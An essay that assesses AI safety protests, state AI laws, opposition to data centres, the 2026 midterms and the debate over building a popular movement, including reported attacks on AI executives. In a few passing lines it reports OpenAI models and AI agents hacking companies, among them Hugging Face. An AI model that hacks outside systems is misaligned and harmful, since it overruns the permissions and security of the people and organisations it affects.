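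Two people took part in PauseAI's first British protest, outside Google DeepMind's London office that year. They were Alistair Stewart, who organised it, and Joseph Miller, who now runs PauseAI UK and described the protest in *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* (Foot, 2026).

In September 2025 two men went on hunger strike. Guido Reichstadter sat outside Anthropic's headquarters in San Francisco. The San Francisco Standard (2025) reports that he called on the company's managers, directors and employees to stop "their reckless actions" immediately. Michaël Trazzi, a former AI researcher, began his strike outside DeepMind a few days later. He told Transformer that a one-day PauseAI protest had been too easy for a company to ignore. Trazzi lasted a week and Reichstadter 30 days, according to Futurism, but neither company stopped its work.

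Estimates of the London march of 28 February 2026 range from 100 people to thousands. Evans (2026), in *My lesson in misery from an anti-AI march*, saw 100 activists at the opening rally. Transformer's *Scream if you want to move slower!* estimates 300 at the peak, while Pull The Plug counted 500 over the whole day. PauseAI (2026) announced more than 300, and a volunteer writing in Extinction Rebellion UK's *March Against the Machines* (2026) described marching with thousands. The best figure is probably about 300, since PauseAI had an incentive to announce a higher one if it could.

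Three weeks later Trazzi's group, Stop the AI Race, marched to three AI companies in San Francisco. Campbell (2026), in *SF protesters call for AI pause at Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI*, reported dozens of people outside Anthropic. The group's event page lists 189 people as having gone, but that figure counts registrations. Trazzi called the march the biggest AI safety protest in American history, which may well be true.

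Mills puts attendance at the London rally of 21 November at around 1,000. In *İngiltere'de yüzlerce eylemci yapay zekaya yönelik daha sert düzenlemeler istedi*, Turkey's state news agency, Anadolu Ajansı, reports only that hundreds marched from the BBC to Downing Street. Two weeks later, the March Against The Machines took the same route behind giant heads of Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg. In *ఏఐ వద్దంటూ రోడ్డెక్కిన జనం*, a report in Telugu, Kumar (2026) calls it a huge protest but gives no number. The organisers asked for democratic oversight and regulation in Pull The Plug's *Sign Up to March Against The Machines*, and didn't mention a pause.

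| Protest | Main demand | Turnout |
|---|---|---|
| London, June 2025 | DeepMind should keep its safety commitments | A few dozen (Transformer) |
| London, 28 February 2026 | Heads of AI companies should publicly support a pause | About 300 at the peak (Transformer) |
| San Francisco, 21 March 2026 | Each company should promise to pause if the others do | Dozens (Campbell) |
| London, 21 November 2026 | A moratorium on advanced AI | Hundreds (Anadolu Ajansı) or about 1,000 (Mills) |
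| London, 5 December 2026 | Democratic oversight and regulation | Hundreds (Mills) |

In *One year of PauseAI UK*, the group's director writes that attendance has doubled roughly every seven months. At that rate, attendance of 300 in February would grow to a little over 700 by late November, which fits either count. PauseAI's own growth may have been faster, because about half of the February marchers came with Pull The Plug.

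Foot reports that tens of thousands of people signed up to the group within days in September, after news of AI agents hacking companies and warnings of a 10 per cent chance of human extinction. Even if only 20,000 signed up and all 1,000 of November's marchers were among them, 95 per cent of those who signed up didn't march, though some of them presumably live far from London.

### How a crowd can change a vote

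Politicians can learn what people think from polls, but protests give them some idea of how much people care, because marching takes far more time than telling a pollster that AI is moving too fast. If 40 parents leave messages for a state senator about voice cloning, the senator can reasonably guess that several hundred others feel the same and that some of them will remember how the senator votes.

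Protests can also raise an issue's salience by getting it into the news, and they can give people who are already worried a group to join. Incumbents may fear that the group will support a rival at the next election. Not all of these effects need a big crowd. The February march had 300 people and got into the Wall Street Journal.

In a 2017 study, the political scientists Ruud Wouters and Stefaan Walgrave showed Belgian politicians television reports of a protest and varied how the protesters appeared. The crowd's size and unity did most to move the politicians towards the protesters' position. The London marches have been neither large nor united. One speaker in February, who had won a court case against Apple, hardly mentioned AI.

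The best evidence that turnout itself matters comes from the Tea Party, the conservative movement that held rallies across the United States on 15 April 2009. Bigger rallies usually happen in places that already sympathise with the cause, so comparing large and small rallies would be misleading. In a 2013 study, Andreas Madestam, Daniel Shoag, Stan Veuger and David Yanagizawa-Drott avoided this problem by using rain, which fell on some of the rallies and kept people at home. They compared places that had been about equally likely to get rain that day, so the wet and dry places should have been politically alike before the rallies.

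Places that had dry weather for the first Tea Party rallies later had stronger local Tea Party groups than places where it rained, and more people there voted Republican in the 2010 midterms. Their representatives in Congress also voted more conservatively. Each additional protester brought the Republicans well over one extra vote, so the rallies must have affected people who didn't attend. A likely reason is that a good first rally produced organisers who were still recruiting a year later.

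Daniel Hungerman and Vivek Moorthy used the same idea to study the first Earth Day, on 22 April 1970. People in places with bad weather that day were less supportive of environmental spending a decade or more later.

Both studies assume that rain affected politics only by reducing turnout. The political scientist Jonathan Mellon has collected nearly 200 other things that researchers have linked to the weather, any of which could make that assumption false. It still seems fairly safe for one day's rain. The Tea Party also had advantages that AI campaigners lack. Hundreds of thousands of people attended, Fox News promoted the rallies, and the movement could work through one of the two main parties. Large protests can also fail. In February 2003 around a million people marched in London against invading Iraq, and Britain joined the invasion the next month.

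### The 3.5 per cent rule

Activists often say that a movement wins once 3.5 per cent of the population takes part. The political scientist Erica Chenoweth derived the figure from a database of campaigns between 1900 and 2006, in which no government seemed to have survived a campaign that involved that share of the population at its peak. That would be about 2.4 million people in Britain and about 12 million in the United States.

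The rule is a poor guide for AI campaigners because the campaigns in the database were trying to overthrow a government or win independence, not to pass a law. Few campaigns got that big, and those that did probably had other strengths, such as support within the army. Chenoweth has since identified two exceptions, Brunei in 1962 and Bahrain in 2011, and warns against treating the figure as a guarantee. Even if London's protests kept doubling every seven months from 1,000 people, they would take about six and a half years to reach the 2.4 million the rule requires.

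A movement doesn't necessarily need 3.5 per cent of the population, since most of the successful campaigns in Chenoweth's data had fewer people than that. *Go Mobilize* looks for lessons in the European protests against genetically modified crops in the late 1990s, which opposed a very profitable technology. Supermarkets withdrew the products, and the European Union approved no new modified crops from 1999 to 2004. The protesters had some luck, because mad cow disease had just destroyed much of the public's trust in food regulators. Shoppers could also hurt the companies by buying something else. The United States kept planting the crops, which is a discouraging precedent because most of the leading AI companies are American.

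### What companies have conceded

Protesters can point to two concessions, both from Google DeepMind. Stop the AI Race says it mainly asked DeepMind in September 2025 for a conditional pause, in which a company stops if all the others do. In January 2026 Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, said at Davos that he would be open to one. The hunger strike may have helped prompt the question, but Hassabis had already signed the extinction statement in 2023 and needed little persuading. A company also risks little by being open to a pause when it can count on a rival to refuse. Trazzi has made a similar complaint about company heads who say what they expect to do without committing to it.

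The other concession was on testing. Google hadn't given Britain's AI Security Institute access to its Gemini 2.5 Pro model before release. PauseAI protested outside DeepMind in June 2025, and in August it published an open letter of complaint from more than 60 British politicians. A couple of months later the institute got early access to the next major model, Gemini 3 Pro. *One year of PauseAI UK* hints that the letter helped. This is plausible, since the demand was specific and easy to meet, but Time had also publicised the lapse and the institute had its own reasons to press Google. If outside pressure made the difference, the politicians' signatures probably mattered more than the few dozen protesters.

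Protesters have asked for more since then. In *Michaël Trazzi's Quick takes*, Trazzi expected about 200 people from 13 groups at a San Francisco march on 11 July 2026. He wanted companies to promise to stop if every other major company and China did too. After Dario Amodei and Sam Altman called for government help in pacing AI, his group announced another march to ask San Francisco to declare an "AI Emergency" and enforce a pause within the city. The city doesn't seem to have done so.

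In September, Amodei called for companies to slow down together, which was fairly close to what protesters had demanded outside his office in March. But by then an OpenAI model had hacked another company, and more than 1,000 AI company employees had signed a letter about pacing. Either event is more likely than the protest to have prompted his call.

### The 99 to 1 vote

On 1 July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI laws from President Trump's main tax and spending bill. The House had already passed a version that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years.

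Two days before the vote, the ban had a reasonable chance of passing, despite the final margin. Republicans held 53 of the 100 seats. If every Democrat opposed the ban, four Republicans could remove it, and only a few had said they would. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, then agreed a compromise with Ted Cruz, the ban's main supporter. The ban would have lasted five years, with exceptions for child safety and for laws protecting artists' voices and likenesses. Critics pointed out that the exceptions didn't cover laws that put an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. Blackburn abandoned the deal the next day. With the ban about to lose, nearly all its supporters, including Cruz, voted against it.

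Organised campaigning probably made a difference here. Child safety groups and right-wing populists, including Steve Bannon, attacked the compromise within hours. Blackburn had built much of her reputation on protecting children online, and Tennessee's music industry had a state law against AI voice cloning to defend.

But much of the opposition came from other officials. Forty state attorneys general had written to Congress against the ban, and so had 17 Republican governors. They were defending their states' powers and would have objected without any campaign. Polls showed that voters disliked the ban too, though probably few were following the details of a budget bill. Street protest played almost no part. Most likely, governors and attorneys general made it respectable for Republicans to oppose the ban, and campaigners then made it very hard for one senator to accept a compromise.

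The victory hasn't been secure. Republican leaders tried to revive the ban in a defence bill later that year and failed. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The following March, the day before the San Francisco protest, the White House proposed a national framework. Campbell reports that Trump wanted Congress to strengthen protections for children while limiting AI companies' liability. The child protections make sense as a concession to parents' groups if those groups were the opponents who mattered most in 2025.

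### Three state laws

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, owes more to persistent legislators and professional advocates than to popular pressure. After Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed its predecessor, SB 1047, in 2024, he asked a group of academics for advice, and their report recommended making companies more open about safety. State Senator Scott Wiener based the new bill on that advice, and Anthropic endorsed it. SB 53 dropped SB 1047's independent audits and its requirement that developers be able to shut a model down. Newsom would probably have signed some transparency law without a campaign, so groups such as Encode, which co-sponsored SB 53, can take more credit for having a bill ready than for his willingness to sign it.

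New York's RAISE Act was more contested. The legislature passed it in June 2025, and technology companies lobbied to weaken it during the six months before Governor Kathy Hochul acted. In December more than 150 parents, some of whom blamed chatbots or social media for a child's death, urged Hochul to sign the bill unchanged. She signed it but made the legislature accept changes that brought it closer to California's law. The changes cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million and removed a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk. The parents may have helped save the bill, but the companies got much of what they wanted in the text.

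Companies still have to report critical safety incidents to New York within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Illinois went further in July 2026 with the first state law to require annual independent audits of the largest AI developers, starting in 2028. California had left that requirement out of SB 53 less than a year earlier, so the industry was apparently less able to block it in Illinois. People in all three states had much the same worries, so general opinion can't explain why the laws differ. Nobody seems to have traced who persuaded legislators in Illinois.

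These three laws cover the most advanced models and the dangers that people in AI safety worry about most. None of them imposes the pause that marchers had been demanding.

### Data centres

Residents have had much more success against data centres. Fortune (2026) reports that opponents blocked or delayed at least 75 projects in the United States, worth $130 billion, between January and March 2026. The count comes from Data Center Watch, which began tracking these disputes in 2023. Ars Technica's *$130 billion in data center projects blocked by protests* (2026) reports that this was the tracker's highest quarterly count, and that the number of opposition groups it knew of had more than doubled to 833. Gizmodo's *75 Data Center Projects Were Disrupted in the First Quarter of 2026* reports that an AI security firm, 10a Labs, runs the tracker. The firm has no obvious reason to favour protesters,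 though it may benefit if companies think local opposition is a risk worth paying to monitor.

The $130 billion figure overstates what residents have stopped, because it includes delayed projects as well as blocked ones. Some of those projects would have failed anyway for lack of electricity or money, and others will move. In August 2025, for example, Tucson's city council unanimously rejected a huge data centre called Project Blue after residents packed public meetings about its use of water. The developer went ahead with plans for the same site outside the city limits. The residents hadn't stopped the data centre, but they had won a cooling system that needs much less water. The largest American technology companies still planned to spend $725 billion in 2026, most of it on data centres.

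Even so, this is the clearest case of public pressure changing decisions about AI. Companies wanted to build and many local officials wanted the tax revenue, so most of these projects would probably have won approval if nobody had opposed them. The decision often belongs to a council of five or seven people who live nearby and can lose their seats by a few hundred votes, which is not true of a treaty on superintelligence.

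Public opinion helps, but it isn't enough on its own to stop a data centre from being built. The Daily Signal's *Data Center Opponents Stage 142 Protests Across 42 States* cites a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which only 14 per cent of people would support an AI data centre in their community. Councils mostly respond when opponents come to the hearing. *The People vs. AI* (Chow and Booth, 2026) describes nearly 200 Republicans and Democrats gathering in Virginia to oppose data centres, about as many people as Trazzi expected at a San Francisco march against AI companies.

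By the summer the opposition had become national. The Arizona Daily Star reports that Humans First coordinated 142 protests in 42 states on one Saturday in July. More than 30 people marched at the New Jersey event. If that was typical, over 4,000 took part across the country, several times as many as at any march about AI risk. Amy Kremer, who leads Humans First, compares the campaign to the early Tea Party. Researchers could now repeat the rainfall study by checking whether candidates who opposed data centres did better in November in places where that Saturday had been dry, but a study of only 142 sites might not detect even a fairly large effect.

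### The 2026 midterms

Public pressure can end political careers through elections. Politicians had an early warning in November 2025, when two Democrats won seats on Georgia's Public Service Commission, which regulates electricity prices. They won more than 60 per cent of the vote in a state that Trump had carried. They had campaigned on rising power bills, which many voters partly blamed on data centres. But city elections held at the same time brought out Democrats, so bills can't explain the whole margin.

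A year later Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins. AI probably wasn't the reason, since voters usually turn against the president's party in midterms and very few people named AI as a top issue. After the election, Transformer concluded that AI didn't seem to have decided votes outside some local races and ballot measures, but that the industry's campaign groups had done poorly and groups favouring AI safety had done well.

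The industry's main network, Leading the Future, had backing from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, the AI company Perplexity and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Its first target was Alex Bores, who had sponsored the RAISE Act in New York's legislature and was running for Congress. Its adverts attacked his earlier work for Palantir, a data company with immigration enforcement contracts, more than his views on AI. This suggests the network didn't expect Democratic voters to punish a candidate for regulating AI. Bores lost, but he had strong opponents, including one endorsed by the retiring congressman, so he might have lost even without the adverts.

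Some of the political money supporting AI safeguards also comes from the AI industry. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour safeguards. The company may well share the public's concerns, but it outspent any grassroots group and was opposing a network funded by people connected to its rivals.

Neither side's record of wins is strong evidence of its influence. Political committees often back candidates who are likely to win, and any group that mostly supported Democrats would look successful in a year like 2026. A fairer test would compare similar districts with and without the spending.

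The midterms may matter more for how they changed politicians' beliefs. Representatives who saw $100 million fail to secure a friendly Congress have less reason to fear the next advertising campaign. Those whose districts have a disputed data centre also have more reason to listen to residents. The new Congress meets in January 2027 and could pass stronger AI laws than the last one would have, but Trump can veto them, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses.

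## Could a popular movement do more harm than good?

A popular movement on AI could backfire by drifting away from the danger that worries its founders most, by making real public concern look bought, or by turning AI into one party's cause. Events in 2026 partly supported each of these fears. They also weakened the case for the AI safety field to stay out, because many people organised against AI without waiting for it.

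The fullest case against a movement is Anton Leicht's *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, published in September 2025. He thinks AI safety has two political assets, authentic public support and the credibility of its experts, and that trying to build a movement puts both at risk. His argument has five premises.

### Premise 1: Useful policy changes faster than a movement can

If a movement had formed in 2023 to demand a halt at GPT-4's level, Leicht writes, its demand would have been basically unworkable two years later. Chinese models had become more competitive, and companies had changed how they divided computing power between training models and running them. A small group of experts can drop an outdated request quickly, but people who have marched for it may see the change as a betrayal. Rules that would stay relevant longer, such as transparency requirements, are too modest to get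 many people to march.

A movement can get around this by demanding a body with the power to set technical limits, instead of demanding a specific limit. Under the Sanders and Casar bill, for example, a new regulator would set the limits and could change them without the movement having to change its demand.

Leicht has since made a better objection, telling ChinaTalk in the summer of 2026 that people who want a pause don't agree on what to pause. Ruth, the invented billing clerk, might be satisfied if companies stopped selling software that does her job. But companies could do that and still build more powerful models for their own use, which is what people worried about loss of control most want to stop. The partners in October's walkout haven't yet had to agree on what to pause.

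### Premise 2: Nobody can see the risk fall

Road safety campaigners could move from seat belts to car design to speed limits because they could count deaths. Leicht points out that there is no such count for the risk of extinction, so members can't tell whether a change of policy is working. Some apparent victories may make things worse. If a company keeps a dangerous model off the market but uses it internally, the public may relax while the danger remains. The OpenAI models that hacked Hugging Face, for example, were test models that weren't on sale.

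Campaigners can count the safety incidents that companies have to report, but a rising number could mean more danger or just more honest reporting. Leicht is mostly right about this. Members will therefore probably prefer victories they can see, and in 2026 those were over data centres. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) counts 41 local ballot measures on data centres across ten states. The industry lost 40 of them, but none of the votes made an advanced AI system easier to control.

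### Premise 3: More popular causes will take over

Leicht expects a movement that recruits people through anger at technology companies to become "an everything bagel of populist commitments". Jobs, inequality and the environment are easier to campaign on than loss of control, so the movement would gradually shift its demands towards them.

Alex McCoy, formerly of Humans First, told Transformer that Congress will act anyway, and that if people in AI safety don't engage in politics, their concerns "will be left out". John Sherman of the AI Risk Network says that those who refuse to take up more immediate worries are "not getting anywhere". *Can we use the populist sentiment as a force for good?*, a post on an effective altruist forum, also argues that the populist movement is happening regardless. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* gives another reason to speak up, which is that when the public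 doesn't rank an issue highly, elites and institutions mostly decide it, and AI companies have plenty of access to both.

Leicht thinks public attention is worth less than this implies. In *Seductive Salience*, an essay from before the midterms, he argues that policy on a prominent issue depends on the general political mood. Once people worry about AI and jobs, for example, they will blame AI for unemployment that has other causes. Public attention works well for blocking things, because a coalition only has to agree on what it dislikes, but poorly for writing precise rules. He would rather advocates and companies settled technical questions quietly and had sensible versions of popular policies ready before politicians turn to bad ones.

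Leicht admits that this approach delays giving the public a say, and that this keeps him up at night. The approach also depends on companies being willing to compromise. He accepts that if they refuse, advocates have a rational reason to go public. A $100 million political network opposed to most regulation looked a lot like a refusal.

The events of 2026 mostly support Leicht's argument about capture. Humans First's turn to data centres is the clearest case. Gage describes a faction of "AI populists" who believe the problem is who controls AI, not the technology itself, whereas people worried about loss of control fear nobody will control it. One adviser to this faction, who managed Zohran Mamdani's general election campaign for mayor of New York, wants the AI safety field to see its work as a fight against corporate power. But the adviser's *I was Zohran's campaign manager* (themayadecline,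 2026) also treats a pause or a ban on superintelligence as a goal worth fighting for, so the original concern hasn't disappeared.

A campaign can protect itself by refusing to take on more issues. In *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community*, Alfour (2026) says that people who advised ControlAI to focus on "current issues" were wrong, and cites the group's success with British lawmakers. But persuading politicians in private meetings doesn't show that the same argument could keep a mass membership united.

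### Premise 4: Sponsored organising makes real concern look fake

Politicians care about 5,000 activists mainly because they may represent many more voters. If a foundation recruited the activists, they are a poor guide to what other voters think. Leicht believes that genuine public anger helped defeat the ban on state AI laws in 2025, and that it would have had less influence if safety funders had spent the previous year organising the populist right.

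As an invented example, suppose Ruth's state senator thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that voters in the district are angry about voice cloning. An angry district would produce 200 phone calls in a week 80 per cent of the time, and a calm one only 10 per cent of the time. After 200 calls, the senator should put the chance of anger at 67 per cent. But if paid organisers could get 200 calls out of a calm district 60 per cent of the time, the same calls should raise the senator's estimate to only 25 per cent.

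Politicians have other evidence, though. They can read polls, and nobody can fake a secret ballot, so a sponsored campaign gives them no reason to doubt the results of 40 lost ballot measures. Activists' calls matter most on questions that pollsters rarely ask about, such as the exact wording of a bill.

Opponents made the charge often in 2026. Attacks on Humans First as a front for effective altruism contributed to its split. In September the Department of War posted "Americanism, not effective altruism", and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, joined in. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) suggests that hostility to AI has grown since the administration began these attacks. The evidence is thin, mostly a single Politico poll, but there is no sign that the attacks made the public less worried. They may still have influenced officials,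 whose views are not polled.

People can face this accusation even if no movement recruited them. In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, Goertzel (2026) alleges that Coxon's resignation from Anthropic was part of an organised media strategy, but accepts that Coxon's fear seems heartfelt. Having like-minded friends is not evidence of such a strategy. If opponents will make this accusation about one man's resignation, the AI safety field can't avoid it just by declining to organise.

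### Premise 5: Protesters' excesses discredit experts

The radical flank effect is the way a movement's most extreme members help or harm its moderates. Leicht accepts that radicals can help, provided the public sees the moderates as clearly separate. He doubts the public would see them that way in AI, where few people can tell the organisations apart and the radicals and moderates may share funders.

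Two experiments published in 2022 by Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg support that condition. A total of 2,772 Americans read about a moderate group and a more radical one within the same movement. When the radical group used tactics such as destroying property, readers supported the moderate group more. The moderate group's description hadn't changed, but it seemed more reasonable by comparison. A radical agenda alone didn't have this effect.

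Feinberg, Willer and Chloe Kovacheff found in 2020 that extreme tactics reduced support for the movement using them, because people identified with it less. So the moderates may gain while the radicals lose, and the cause as a whole could end up better or worse off. Readers in the 2022 experiments also knew exactly which group had done what, whereas someone who hears on the news that an "AI doomer" attacked an executive isn't told which group was responsible.

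After Just Stop Oil disrupted London's M25 motorway in November 2022, a survey of the British public found that people who had become more aware of the group also became more supportive of Friends of the Earth. This finding may not apply to AI, because Friends of the Earth was already a household name, which no moderate AI group is, and blocking a road is very different from attacking a person.

### Violence and threats

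On 21 November 2025, OpenAI told staff in San Francisco to stay inside its offices after a reported threat from a former member of the protest group Stop AI. According to Stop AI, he had renounced nonviolence and assaulted a member who refused him access to the group's money. The group said it had expelled him and warned the police. Nobody at OpenAI was hurt.

Before dawn on 10 April 2026, somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's San Francisco home. Police arrested a 20-year-old man outside OpenAI's headquarters, where he was allegedly trying to break in. Transformer reports that officers found a document listing the names and home addresses of other AI executives. He had reportedly written online about existential risk and posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server. PauseAI said it "unequivocally condemns" the attack and all violence, intimidation and harassment. The claims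 about what the man did and why were allegations as of that spring, not court findings.

Within 48 hours, police arrested two more people over shots fired at the same house, then released them pending investigation. They reportedly had no connection with the first man, and no motive is publicly known. Nobody was hurt in either attack, according to jasmi.news' *AI populism's warning shots*. It also describes a shooting in Indiana, where Ron Gibson, a local councilman who had recently approved a data centre, woke to 13 gunshots and found a note reading "NO DATA CENTERS". Violence is therefore a danger for campaigns against data centres as well as campaigns about extinction.

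Most prominent people in AI safety condemned the attacks on Altman's home, including some of his harshest critics, while many Instagram users cheered. But people inside the field have also used violent language. Sherman, one of the people arguing hardest for a broad movement, provided a good example of what Leicht fears. The Center for AI Safety parted with him about two weeks after hiring him to lead public engagement, when clips surfaced of him telling podcast listeners that the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the labs. Sherman said he regretted the words and had meant that the public would reasonably want to shut the work down.

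Transformer argues that organising makes violence less likely because it gives angry people something useful to do, and notes that decades of climate activism haven't led to many attacks on oil executives. The argument is reasonable, but nobody has tested it for AI. Groups can at least tell the police when a member frightens them, as Stop AI says it did.

### Conclusion: Support narrow groups instead

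Leicht concludes that funders and expert organisations should publicly keep away from movement-building. He would instead support a mix of narrow groups, each speaking for people with a definite stake, such as workers, artists or the young. There is less to capture in a narrow group, and its mistakes do less damage to AI safety because people don't see it as an AI safety group. His model is Encode, which combined its standing as a youth organisation with work on laws against child sexual abuse material.

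Loss of control has no obvious constituency, which is a problem for this plan. Artists can speak for artists, but no existing group would prioritize limiting the most powerful models over its own members' interests. Encode did work on catastrophic risk, in California's SB 53, but partly because it is broader than Leicht suggests. Narrow groups that depend on the same few donors would also face the same accusation of astroturfing.

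Leicht doesn't seem to have published a reassessment since the midterms. In his summer interview, he said he wouldn't be surprised if AI remained a fairly minor issue in the campaign, and predicted that both parties would enter 2027 feeling they had to act. His remark about the campaign now looks too cautious. In an exit poll, 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. But Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation*, note that more people said this of corruption and the cost of living. Leicht's prediction about 2027 looks sound. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, thinks strong AI legislation has become much more likely.

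That brings Leicht closer to McCoy, since both now expect Congress to act. Advice not to start a movement is also less useful once people have voted down data centres in ten states. Leicht and McCoy still disagree about whether experts do more good working inside that movement or preparing bills for the politicians it frightens, but different organisations can take on each task.

### Who pays

Campaigners for AI safety can no longer claim to be heavily outspent, at least in elections. Gage reports that political committees focused on AI spent $72.3 million on the midterms, and those favouring safeguards spent $44.4 million of that.

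| Network | Main donors | Result in November |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz, and Greg and Anna Brockman | Lost all three competitive Senate and House races it picked |
| Public First | Anthropic, which gave $40 million | Its Democrats won and its Republicans mostly lost |
| Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together | Technology workers, teachers' unions and Democratic donors | All ten candidates they opposed lost |

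Gage counts 11 defeats in the last row because both groups opposed Senator Jon Husted. Gage also warns that most of the groups' targets were Republicans in a very bad year for Republicans. Leading the Future may also have been running out of support. Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, report that the group received no new donations in the quarter before the election, though it finished with more than $20 million unspent.

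Anthropic's gift to Public First, which has grown from an initial $20 million, creates an obvious conflict of interest because the company would have to obey the rules that Public First campaigns for. Anthropic's chief executive calls a pause undesirable. The company can sincerely want regulation and still prefer rules that it finds acceptable.

Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, extends this complaint from one company to the whole movement, arguing that effective altruists are too entangled with AI companies and too willing to let AI take over from people, and that "humanists" should lead instead. Anthropic's stock market listing makes the charge of entanglement more serious. If a campaign's donors held most of their wealth in AI shares and a freeze would halve the share price, the campaign would lose about half its future income by winning.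 That could influence which policies seem realistic even if nobody is corrupt.

Alexander Berger, who runs the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, projects that AI wealth will add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI both go public (Stan, 2026, *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*). That figure covers all causes, and AI safety would get only part of it. Coefficient Giving funds Redwood Research, one of the two organisations that OpenAI asked to investigate the Hugging Face attack. Money from AI shares could therefore pay for much of the independent scrutiny of AI companies.

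Williams's article is two weeks old and doesn't seem to have drawn a detailed reply. Olvera (2026) covers some of the same ground in an earlier defence, *Effective Altruism is about asking questions*, which argues that AI safety is becoming a separate movement that many people join because they care about AI, not because of effective altruism. Olvera also stresses effective altruism's work on malaria and poverty, and says that those who expect extinction are a loud minority. This is a fair answer to people who treat effective altruists as a single bloc, but it doesn't address the shares.

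Campaigns can limit the problem with rules about gifts. Humans in Control refuses money from the founders and top executives of leading AI companies, the donors with the most power over those companies. But it still allows gifts from ordinary employees, who can also own a lot of shares. A stricter rule could require large donors to disclose their holdings, or limit how much of the budget may come from shareholders in AI companies. Either rule would cost a small group money it badly needs. themayadecline, who advises Guardrails Alliance, recommends not expecting any leading AI company to be an ally once serious limits are under consideration, although Guardrails Alliance takes money from AI industry employees.

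### AI as a party issue

In September, neither party was willing to take advantage of voters' mistrust of AI companies, according to *Democrat and Republican Politicians Are Both Terrified to Go Against the AI Industry* (Wilkins, 2026). Two months later, Newton wrote in *The AI backlash needs a plan* (2026) that Democrats had a mandate to rein those companies in. Newton, whose fiancé works at Anthropic, gives the example of Gina Hinojosa, who unseated the Republican governor of Texas after promising an immediate moratorium on data centres. In Ohio, Sherrod Brown beat Jon Husted after calling him "the face of data centers".

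Gage says the AI populists want to make Democrats the party that stands up to AI money. Public First tried to support both parties, but the only notable winner among its Republicans was Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska. The others may have lost simply because they were Republicans, but their defeat leaves fewer Republicans in Congress with a reason to defend AI safety to their own party.

Democrats can't do much alone. The morning after the election, Hashim thought they might end up with 56 senators and as many as 261 representatives. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, so Democrats would need four Republicans. To override a veto from President Trump, they would need 11 Republican senators and 29 Republican representatives. Even a law that passed on party lines would be an obvious target for the next Republican majority.

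Voters are less divided than these campaigns suggest. More than half of Republicans think AI is moving too fast, and data centres have angry opponents in both parties. The danger is that voters start to take their opinions on AI from their party. Effective altruism makes it easier for Republican leaders to encourage this, because about 70 per cent of its members lean left, according to a 2024 survey that Forlini cites. The split at Humans First therefore looks less like a failure, since a conservative group with its own leader can ask for those Republican votes in a way that Sanders can't.
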